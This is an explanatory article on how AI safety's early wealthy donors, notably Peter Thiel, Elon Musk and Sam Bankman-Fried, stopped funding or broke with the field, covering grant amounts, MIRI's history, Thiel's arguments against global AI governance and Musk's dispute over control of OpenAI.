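# How AI safety's early wealthy patrons turned away or failed, and what it cost the field

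## Who the early patrons were and what they paid for

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of it. From about 2005, a handful of rich technologists paid for much of the early work, but several of them did not stay. Peter Thiel, one of the first large donors, came to oppose the field. Elon Musk broke with OpenAI, the AI laboratory he had helped to found, and started a rival. Sam Bankman-Fried committed fraud and lost his fortune. Other donors kept paying, and the field still depends on them.

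### Why universities and governments paid for so little

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes two dangers. People might use very capable AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, or someone might build a powerful system whose goals conflict with human interests. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simplified example of the second danger, a machine ordered to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips. The harm comes from a badly chosen goal, which the machine interprets correctly. The alignment problem is the task of designing systems that follow their users' intentions, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* treats it as one part of the wider field of AI safety.

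AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014. Almost all of that spending was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In the same year, the US National Science Foundation spent $184.87 million, about a hundred times as much, on its division for information and intelligent systems, according to figures that AI Impacts collected. The comparison is rough because that division funds much besides AI, and the $1.75 million leaves out computer scientists who worked on checking and controlling software for other reasons.

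Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which set out Open Philanthropy's plans, gave some reasons for the gap. Academic AI and machine learning offered researchers little incentive to work on the question. Some government funders were interested but seemed to operate under heavy constraints. Few people at the small safety organisations had much experience of mainstream AI research, and most of those organisations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Karnofsky also thought the technology might be more than a century away and that such early work could turn out to be futile, but he considered philanthropists better placed than most to take that long-term risk.

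Some evidence suggests that the field was shorter of funders than of willing researchers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, invited academics to apply for grants from money that Musk had promised. It received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, but had planned to award about $6 million. Applying takes little commitment, so these numbers are weak evidence of interest. Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals and thought they were strong overall, but found fewer very strong ones than it had expected from FLI's estimate.

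### The patrons

Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and became a venture capitalist. His foundation has given MIRI $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026. The dates are less certain. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a summary without sources, says he offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2015 as the last year he gave in the area. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014, so Thiel's total over roughly a decade equals about sixteen months of fundraising at that rate.

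Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his concern about AI to his early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Tallinn later co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he gave money to MIRI and to Bostrom's institute.

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced a $10 million donation to FLI in January 2015. It paid for the first grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. The 37 winning projects included research on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, how AI systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep human control over weapons, as well as work at MIRI. Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford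 and Cambridge University research* (2015). In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to FLI's first round of grants, and in 2016 it made AI safety one of its focus areas.

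Two patrons made their money in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of the token Shiba Inu in 2021. Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. FTX financed the Future Fund, a grantmaking body, from February 2022 until the exchange failed that November.

By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes explicitly about AI safety, and AI Impacts put the field's spending at about $6.6 million. Most of the money for technical work at universities came through FLI, largely from Musk. In the same survey, AI Impacts warned that this round of academic grants would end in 2018 and might leave a "funding cliff". The grants had a fixed term, so this could happen without any dispute between funders and researchers.

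### Gifts, investments and pledges

A grantee, the person or organisation that receives a grant, owes the donor no shares or part of any later profit, whereas an investor gets a stake. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that the company took both kinds of money. Musk donated about $38 million. When OpenAI announced a profit-making subsidiary in March 2019, he asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the subsidiary in return for a partnership interest and rights to up to $20 billion of its profits.

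Tallinn both invested in Faculty, a London AI company, and donated to it. His investment firm held just under 9% of the company when he gave it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for safety research, in two instalments in 2018 and 2020. Kahn reports that the gifts helped Faculty hire several specialists.

Whether a patron invested or donated matters when they leave. An investor who loses faith can sell the stake, perhaps at a large profit, and the company keeps the original money. A donor can stop giving but has little hold over money already given. Musk made some of his gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts where the donor no longer owns the money but may recommend payments. The judge accepted, however, that a donor like Musk may sue to enforce the purpose of a charitable gift. A patron's bankruptcy is harder on grantees, because the estate may demand back money they have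 already received, which is known as a clawback.

At its launch, OpenAI said that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He paid less than 4% of that. Altman had privately asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and Musk paid more than that. Other backers apparently fell short too. According to a co-founder's notes from late 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had not contributed.

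The amount Musk gave OpenAI was in doubt for years. He wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, then told an interviewer it was around $50 million. TechCrunch went through tax and state filings and could trace only about $15 million to him with certainty, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. In 2024 OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Much of the confusion probably arose because Musk gave indirectly, and money that passes through another charity or a donor-advised fund reaches the recipient under that body's name. The best available figure is $38 million, because it appears in the ruling's undisputed facts and Musk gave the same number under oath.

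Nobody knows what a gift of cryptocurrency is worth until someone sells it. Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for his tokens because there were so few buyers. FLI got roughly $500 million, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report by the news site The Block. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts the gift at $665.8 million, which may be the tokens' market price on the day he gave them.

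The table lists the main gifts for which a figure exists. It also includes the Future Fund, without giving its totals. MIRI's totals for donors who have given in the past five years include matching funds that their gifts attracted, so they somewhat overstate what the donors themselves gave.

| Donor | Recipient | Years | Pledged | Paid | What became of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
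| Thiel (Thiel Foundation) | MIRI | 2006 to 2015, both uncertain | Offers to match other gifts | $1,627,000, per MIRI | Stopped giving, later opposed the field |
| Tallinn | MIRI | By 2011 onwards | None known | $1,631,447 with matching funds, per MIRI | Still a donor to the field |
| Musk | FLI | From 2015 | $10 million | Uncertain; at most $6 million in the first round, per Open Philanthropy | FLI now refuses money from his AI company |
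| Musk | OpenAI | 2016 to 2020 | Up to $1 billion | About $38 million, per FindLaw | Left the board in 2018, founded a rival in 2023, sued in 2024 and lost in 2026 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna (Open Philanthropy) | FLI | 2015 | At least $1 million | $1,186,000, per Open Philanthropy | Still major donors to the field |
| Moskovitz and Tuna (Open Philanthropy) | MIRI | From 2016 | Not totalled | $15,925,143 with matching funds, per MIRI | Still major donors to the field |
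| Buterin | FLI | 2021 | None; an outright gift | Uncertain; roughly $500 million after sale, per TodayOnChain | Remains FLI's largest donor, but has criticised its turn to politics |
| Bankman-Fried (Alameda Research) | MIRI | Uncertain | None known | $132,226, per MIRI | Ended with the collapse of his companies |
| Bankman-Fried (Future Fund) | Many grantees | 2022 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Closed in November 2022 with grants unpaid |

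There were always other large donors besides these six households. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists three anonymous Ethereum investors among the donors who have given it at least $500,000.

Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first-round awards at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 of that, which leaves about $5.3 million from Musk. His donation came with the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy noted that this made it almost impossible to use the full $6 million if any winning project ran for less than three years.

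### Three ways to lose a patron

Thiel changed his mind and stopped giving, and he later came to see the fear of AI as itself a danger. A grantee that loses a donor this way keeps the money it has received but has to find the next year's funding elsewhere, and its former donor may also argue publicly against its work.

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a for-profit company that competes with OpenAI, and put money into it that might have gone to a nonprofit. While still on OpenAI's board, he had also helped recruit one of its scientists, Andrej Karpathy, to his own company Tesla. His lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's views had also changed, since he testified that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders before he left. But unlike Thiel, he continued to say that AI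 was dangerous.

Bankman-Fried stopped funding AI safety because he ran out of money, not because he changed his mind about it. His grantees had almost no warning, and some had to worry about returning money they had already spent.

Grantees can also break with their patrons. The Future of Life Institute began its grantmaking with Musk's money, but it now accepts nothing from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The institute's *Finances* lists Musk's SpaceXAI among those companies.

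A donor may stay in the field but stop funding some kinds of work, as Good Ventures did in 2024 when it withdrew from several areas. For a grantee in one of those areas, this is much like losing the donor altogether, though the field's total funding may hardly change. Buterin's disagreement with FLI is a milder case. He worries about large, coordinated political campaigns funded with sums like his gift, but he gave the money unconditionally and FLI already has it.

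Thiel, Musk and Bankman-Fried were only some of the early patrons. Tallinn helped found FLI more than a decade ago and still sits on its board, and his total gifts to MIRI are within $5,000 of Thiel's. Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, have given MIRI nearly ten times as much as either Tallinn or Thiel.

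## Peter Thiel's turn from funder to opponent

### Gifts, Summits and DeepMind

Thiel began giving to the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in January 2013, in the winter of 2005. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute opened a fundraising drive on 20 December 2005, with Thiel matching donations up to $100,000. The drive reached the full amount and closed in February 2006, and Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisers the same month. The drive's dates are probably why some accounts date his first gift to 2005 and others to 2006.

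In May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford about the possibility that machines smarter than people would transform the world. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped create it, according to a passage from the book *The Optimist* in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. The Summit took place every year through 2012 and drew futurists, AI researchers and science fiction writers.

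The Institute, a nonprofit worried about dangerous AI, also helped DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, find early money. Accounts of DeepMind's founding usually credit Yudkowsky with introducing two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel around the time of the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong with a partial transcript of one of his interviews and comments on it, mentions that Thiel became a major investor in the company.

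Thiel's gifts mattered most while the Institute was small. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of its tax returns, lists $125,000 from Thiel in 2007, and $123,000 and $75,000 from two other donors. Reinhart found that a few large donors supplied most of the revenue and that the Institute did not have enough money to operate for a year without them. In February 2011, its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His gift was therefore between 36% and 50% of the Institute's income and would have covered half of its annual expenses.

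Three years later Thiel gave the same amount, but it was a much smaller share of MIRI's funding. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $250,000 from him between March 2013 and February 2014, about 15% of what MIRI raised. The programmer Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, and other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. Thiel again gave his money as a match, offering three dollars for every dollar from people who had previously given less than $5,000 and now gave at least that much.

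This match, which closed in January 2014, is Thiel's last gift with a clear date and amount. Timelines reports that his support continued until 2015 but gives no figure for the final year. The four dated gifts add up to $725,000. If MIRI's total of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation includes what Thiel gave in his own name, about $900,000 more must have come in other years.

Thiel did not stop funding MIRI for lack of money. The Thiel Foundation's tax filing for 2014, *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), shows that it paid nearly $8 million in grants that year and had almost $26 million in assets. Another $250,000 for MIRI would have been about 3% of that year's grants.

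### Did the Institute change, or did Thiel?

Thiel gave his own account in a January 2023 speech to the Oxford Union, a debating society. According to the transcript in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he remembered the early Institute as utopian and "accelerationist", meaning it wanted technology to advance faster, with a little care. By 2015, when he got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He thought the group had moved from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something "Luddite", or hostile to new technology.

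He said that a post by Yudkowsky in April 2022 had finally confirmed this suspicion. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, so MIRI should adopt a "Death with Dignity" strategy and help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but the pessimism was real. Two months later, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave many reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

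Thiel's description of the early Institute best fits the years before he began funding it. In 2000 Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity", and the Institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI that could improve itself. It began a programming language for this purpose. But between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2005 the Institute gave talks at Stanford and elsewhere on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. That year Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. Thiel made his first gift that December. At Oxford, Thiel himself recalled that people in those days called AI dangerous and expected to work hard to make it friendly.

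Thiel was partly right, though, because the Institute did lose enthusiasm for building AI during the years he funded it. Timelines traces this change through the purposes the Institute declared on its tax forms. In 2007 its purpose was to develop safe artificial general intelligence, but by 2010 it was to develop the theory behind it. From 2013 MIRI put research first and would build an AI only "as necessary". In 2008 the Institute had backed OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by Ben Goertzel, the Institute's research director. It then gave the project less priority, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and published an essay against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". The Institute sold the Summit in 2012 and turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013. A donor who had helped to start the Summits could easily have found the later organisation less exciting.

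Losing enthusiasm is still very different from opposing AI, and the appeal that Thiel matched in late 2013 is hard to reconcile with his story. MIRI asked for money to hire researchers on Friendly AI and run workshops for them. Its list of recent achievements included a paper called "Racing to the Precipice" and a launch party for *Our Final Invention*, a book that discussed MIRI's work at length. Anyone who read the appeal would have known that MIRI was worried, and Thiel still offered $250,000.

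MIRI's clearest change came years after Thiel stopped funding it. By its own account (MIRI, 2025), it worked until about 2022 mainly on technical research meant to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It then turned to warning people about the race to build such systems. In March 2023, two months after Thiel's speech, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. In 2024 MIRI adopted the goal of persuading the major powers to halt work on the most advanced systems.

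"Luddite" was a poor description of MIRI in 2015 and became a better one after Thiel used it, though it still fits only loosely. In a 2025 article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky asked for a treaty to stop all companies at once from racing to superintelligence, arguing that current methods don't give anyone enough control over how a smart AI turns out. He had spent two decades trying to make a safe one possible and no longer expected anyone to manage it in time. This answers the charge that he is hostile to technology as such, but not Thiel's complaint about where a ban would lead.

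Thiel's opinions also changed. He supported people who were already warning about AI, and in 2013 he was still close enough to the movement to speak at the first Effective Altruism Summit. He stopped his support around 2015 and later came to regard their remedy as worse than the problem. The dates do not support his explanation for leaving, given about eight years after the events, that he had funded an accelerationist project whose members only later came to see AI as dangerous. It may still be an honest memory of how the group felt to him.

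### The case against a world state

Thiel does not think AI is safe. He set out his view most fully in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He began with stagnation, arguing that computers have improved enormously over the past half century while aviation, medicine and the rest of the physical world have advanced much less. He prefers to judge progress by whether people do better than their parents did at the same age, and he thinks millennials have a harder time. He also reckons that the world has perhaps 100 times as many PhDs as in 1924, so if science is advancing only as fast as it was then, the average PhD achieves 1% as much.

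He admits that this slowdown has many possible causes, including bad schools, overregulation and the exhaustion of easy discoveries, but he stresses fear. His main example, from the interview in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, is nuclear power. In his account, the decisive event was India's bomb in the mid-1970s, which showed how short the step was from reactors to weapons. Governments could then have accepted an openly unequal system in which only some countries had reactors, or created a world authority strong enough to police all of them. Instead, they regulated nuclear power so heavily that new plants became too expensive to build.

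Thiel grants that this sort of caution may have saved the world, since there might be nobody left if every dangerous technology had kept accelerating. But he also thinks the caution did serious harm, because fifty years of stagnation have "deeply deranged our society".

AI raises the same choice. A country that restricts AI on its own will fall behind those that do not, so people who fear the technology have reason to ask for worldwide rules and an authority that can enforce them. Thiel points to proposals for "global compute governance", which he attributes to the research organisation RAND. These would put the computing power used for AI under international control. An authority strong enough to do that everywhere could become totalitarian, and he believes nobody could then undo it. He does not explain why in detail, but one possible reason is that a world government would have no foreign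 rivals to defeat or outlast it, as past tyrannies did, and its subjects could not flee abroad, as people sometimes could before.

Thiel wants to add totalitarian world government to the usual list of existential risks, at the same level as nuclear war and engineered diseases. He criticizes people who worry about such risks because each tends to concentrate on one danger and overlook the danger posed by the proposed remedy.

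Bostrom had followed much of this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but someone may eventually draw a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, for example, a few people would want to use one, and ordinary policing could not stop them all. Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require the last two, and he describes what the policing might involve, including constant surveillance of everyone.

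At Oxford, Thiel cited Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as an example of where the fear of technology leads. The paper supports his account of the logic, since Bostrom, a prominent philosopher of existential risk, starts from dangerous inventions and arrives at mass surveillance and global government. It is much weaker evidence that people who worry about existential risk want a world state, because Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true and asks what would follow if it were. He also raises Thiel's own objection, that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

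Much of the disagreement depends on how many percentage points global control of AI would subtract from the chance of human extinction (*x*) and add to the chance of permanent tyranny (*y*). If the two outcomes are equally bad, control does more harm than good only when *y* is greater than *x*. If extinction is worse, *y* has to be greater still. Thiel gives no figure for either and says such risks are hard to measure because there is only one world. Someone who expects extinction without a ban, as Yudkowsky does, could accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid it, but someone who puts the danger from AI at 1% could not. Thiel is right that such a tyranny would be irreversible, but extinction would be too, so irreversibility alone cannot settle which risk to take.

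Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from worldwide rules to a world state. Countries can sign a treaty on one technology and keep their own armies, courts and elections. By his own account, governments were frightened of nuclear technology and still did not form a world government. But the treaty Yudkowsky wants would be unusually demanding. His 2023 proposal allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, and it set a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If dangerous models needed less computing power, inspectors would have to watch more machines. A regime that started with a few large data centres could end up reaching much further, so Thiel's worry seems reasonable on this point.

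AI could also produce a tyranny without any treaty. In August 2024 Thiel described AI as a technology that would give the Chinese Communist Party even more control, though with some chance of losing it. If AI can strengthen an authoritarian government, leaving it unregulated does not avoid the outcome he fears. To support his argument, he would then have to compare the risk of tyranny from a treaty with the risk from unregulated AI, which he has not done.

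His explanation of stagnation is also open to dispute. One reader of the LessWrong transcript replied that civilian reactors are close to weapons technology partly because they descend from military designs, and that regulators stopped research that could have separated the two. If so, regulation helped cause the problem it was responding to. Another reader considered uranium enrichment a bigger concern than the reactors. Neither reply addresses the argument about world government, which doesn't depend on whether technology slowed down.

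### From "winning the arguments" to the Antichrist

Thiel's tone hardened between 2024 and 2025, although his argument hardly changed. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he did not like effective altruists or Luddites but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He thought AI's supporters in Silicon Valley were doing a poor job of persuading ordinary people that AI would be good for them. If the most positive story they could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like horses, he said, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. He predicted that governments would regulate or even outlaw AI.

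Rogan objected that China would never go along with global rules. Thiel was less sure, because the Communist Party cares intensely about control and might hold back a technology that could threaten its power. He stressed that this was speculation. A writer on LessWrong credited him with making the strongest case he could against racing China, even though he had money in AI companies that stood to gain from a race.

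Two months later, in the Hoover interview, Thiel repeated that effective altruists were winning the debate. He also agreed with them in part, saying that AI had many dangerous "corner cases" and that people should be really careful. He gave the example of drones. An enemy can jam the link to a human operator, so armies have a reason to let drones choose their own targets.

In the same interview he put his political argument into religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before the end of history. Thiel identified this figure with a one-world state, and Armageddon with the final catastrophe that uncontrolled technology might bring. He wanted a narrow path that avoided both. Much of his thinking came from René Girard, a literary scholar at Stanford who read the Bible's apocalyptic prophecies as predictions of what humans would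 do to one another once they had powerful enough weapons.

Thiel named his former grantee, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the first of four private lectures in San Francisco, on 15 September 2025. He said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, but the modern one would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. The Washington Post obtained recordings and reported the remark in October, and Gizmodo pointed out that Thiel had helped to start Yudkowsky's career. Thiel was describing a type of person, which is milder than calling Yudkowsky the Antichrist, but the description was inaccurate. Yudkowsky was asking for a halt to the race for superintelligence, not to all science.

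Thiel then put these ideas into print, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. He first published a co-written essay, "Voyages to the End of the World", in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. In March 2026 he repeated the lectures in Rome, near the Vatican, and Church institutions objected. By July he had published a second essay in *First Things*, written with Sam Wolfe.

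In that second essay, the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety. Thiel and Wolfe took him from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the world admires the Antichrist as a humanitarian before submitting to him. Their modern version cites climate change, nuclear war and AI to justify giving global institutions more power. By Lichtenberg's account, people such as Thunberg and Yudkowsky now appear as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who mean no harm but help to build the treaties and regulations that he would later use. This claim is more careful than the one in San Francisco because Yudkowsky no longer has to resemble the Antichrist, only to help him unknowingly.

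Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks very much like anyone who might regulate Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company whose government contracts, in Lichtenberg's view, depend on light oversight, and he has invested in many AI companies. These financial interests are a reason to examine his argument closely, but they do not refute it, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. His more serious objection is that if regulators are helping the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. In 2024 Thiel had weighed the dangers of AI against the dangers of controlling it, and his religious argument leaves much less room for such a comparison.

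### What the field lost

Thiel's money was easy to replace, and much bigger donors came later. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports almost as much in donations for 2014 as for 2013, even though the 2013 total included McCaleb's one-off gift of about $525,000. According to Soares (2015), MIRI's new executive director, its summer 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors and was its largest until then. That was about two and a half times what Thiel had given in each of his larger known years.

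If Thiel had kept giving MIRI $250,000 a year, he would have donated another $2.75 million from 2015 to the end of 2025. MIRI sought $6 million in a single fundraiser in late 2025. The $2.75 million estimate could be far too low, since Thiel might have increased his gifts as the field grew if he had stayed enthusiastic. It also leaves out donations that his matching offers would have attracted. But his two best-documented gifts, made three years apart, were for the same amount, and nothing in his record suggests that he was about to give on a larger scale.

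Thiel's early money probably did more than its size suggests. MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. Of the roughly 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote many of those posts between 2006 and 2009, when the Institute was paying him a salary and Thiel was one of its main donors. So Thiel helped pay for the writing that brought in the donors who replaced him. Yudkowsky might have written it without Thiel's money, perhaps more slowly or alongside another job, but the Institute had few other sources of funding in those years.

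The damage from his opposition is harder to estimate. Thiel has a large audience and political allies in the US government, and as a former patron he can claim to know the people he is attacking. But Lichtenberg notes that Thiel has spent thirty years arguing that regulation is the main obstacle to technological progress. He would probably have opposed international controls on AI even if he had never given money to MIRI. He could support MIRI while it was trying to make advanced AI safe enough to build, but a donor with his politics was always likely to oppose it once it began asking governments to forbid building advanced AI.

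## Elon Musk's gifts and his break with OpenAI

### The academic grants

Musk announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, after taking part in the institute's conference on the future of AI. He was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER's announcement (2015), most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. AI Impacts estimated that the gift was almost six times what the whole AI safety field had spent the year before.

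The institute invited proposals for research projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres on policy and forecasting. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute while proposals came in and reviewers judged them, then added its own money. On 1 July the institute named 37 research teams that would share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

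Most of the grants were small. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). This was probably the £1 million that the Oxford and Cambridge centres shared, since the two sums were nearly equal at that year's exchange rate. The other 36 teams would then have averaged about $150,000 each. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *And the winners are…* that the institute would pay the money over three years, so a typical team had roughly $50,000 a year, enough for perhaps one graduate student.

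Grants of that size were too small to fund new laboratories, but they gave established academics a reason to try a subject that almost nobody else would pay for. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Malay Mail (2015) that all the investment so far had gone into making AI systems more intelligent.

Musk gave the institute a fixed sum for a stated purpose, and other people did the work. His next commitment was much larger and open-ended, and he helped lead the organisation that received it.

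### The billion-dollar pledge

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. According to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, they concluded after months of discussion that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence. They agreed to treat safety as a basic requirement, but the nonprofit's legal purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Most of what Musk gave OpenAI therefore went to building AI, so it can't all be counted as money for AI safety.

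Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others in December 2024, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to include, so they are better evidence of what people wrote on a given day than of the whole story.

When OpenAI launched, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) attributed the pledge to the donors as a group, but some press accounts credit it to Musk. Both could be right if he had agreed to cover whatever the others did not give. Most of the money never came. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13% of the pledge.

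Musk's $38 million was a little under 29% of those contributions. He has claimed that he gave roughly 60% of the initial funding, according to VCPost's *Judge Rules Elon Musk Can Take OpenAI Lawsuit Against Sam Altman* (2026). That would put the total at about $63 million, less than half of what OpenAI reported receiving. He may well have supplied most of the money in the first two years, before other donors caught up.

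Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in rent for its offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent from his total giving leaves enough for about five quarterly payments. He made those payments at a rate of $20 million a year, about three times what AI Impacts estimated the whole safety field spent in 2016.

### Computing costs and the fight for control

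In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for what they wanted to build. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk, in an email that OpenAI has since published, that universities had once been able to compete with Google because a large cluster of computers let researchers run more experiments but did not make any single experiment faster. New methods could spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He said OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, within a month or two. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to get enough computing power.

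A month later Sutskever said he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The purchase would cost at most $12 million, and running the processors would cost $5 million to $6 million over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted the staff to grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

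The next day, 13 July, Brockman reported on a meeting with Musk. According to his notes, Musk said a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

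For the next six weeks they argued about who would control the new company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, wrote on 4 September that Musk sounded nearly immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI says that on one call he said he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to serve as the new company.

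OpenAI says Musk demanded "absolute control" in these talks, but in his own email he wrote that he would clearly control the company at first, that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have about a quarter of the influence. The rules he proposed did not guarantee this. Musk could appoint four directors and the other founders three, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four could therefore have blocked any new director and preserved his majority for as long as he liked.

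Brockman and Sutskever saw this risk late. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They believed him when he said he did not want this, but feared he would change his mind once the company was close to success. They also could not understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether building AI was really his main motive. They admitted that the thought of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

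Musk answered nine minutes later. He told them either to start something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

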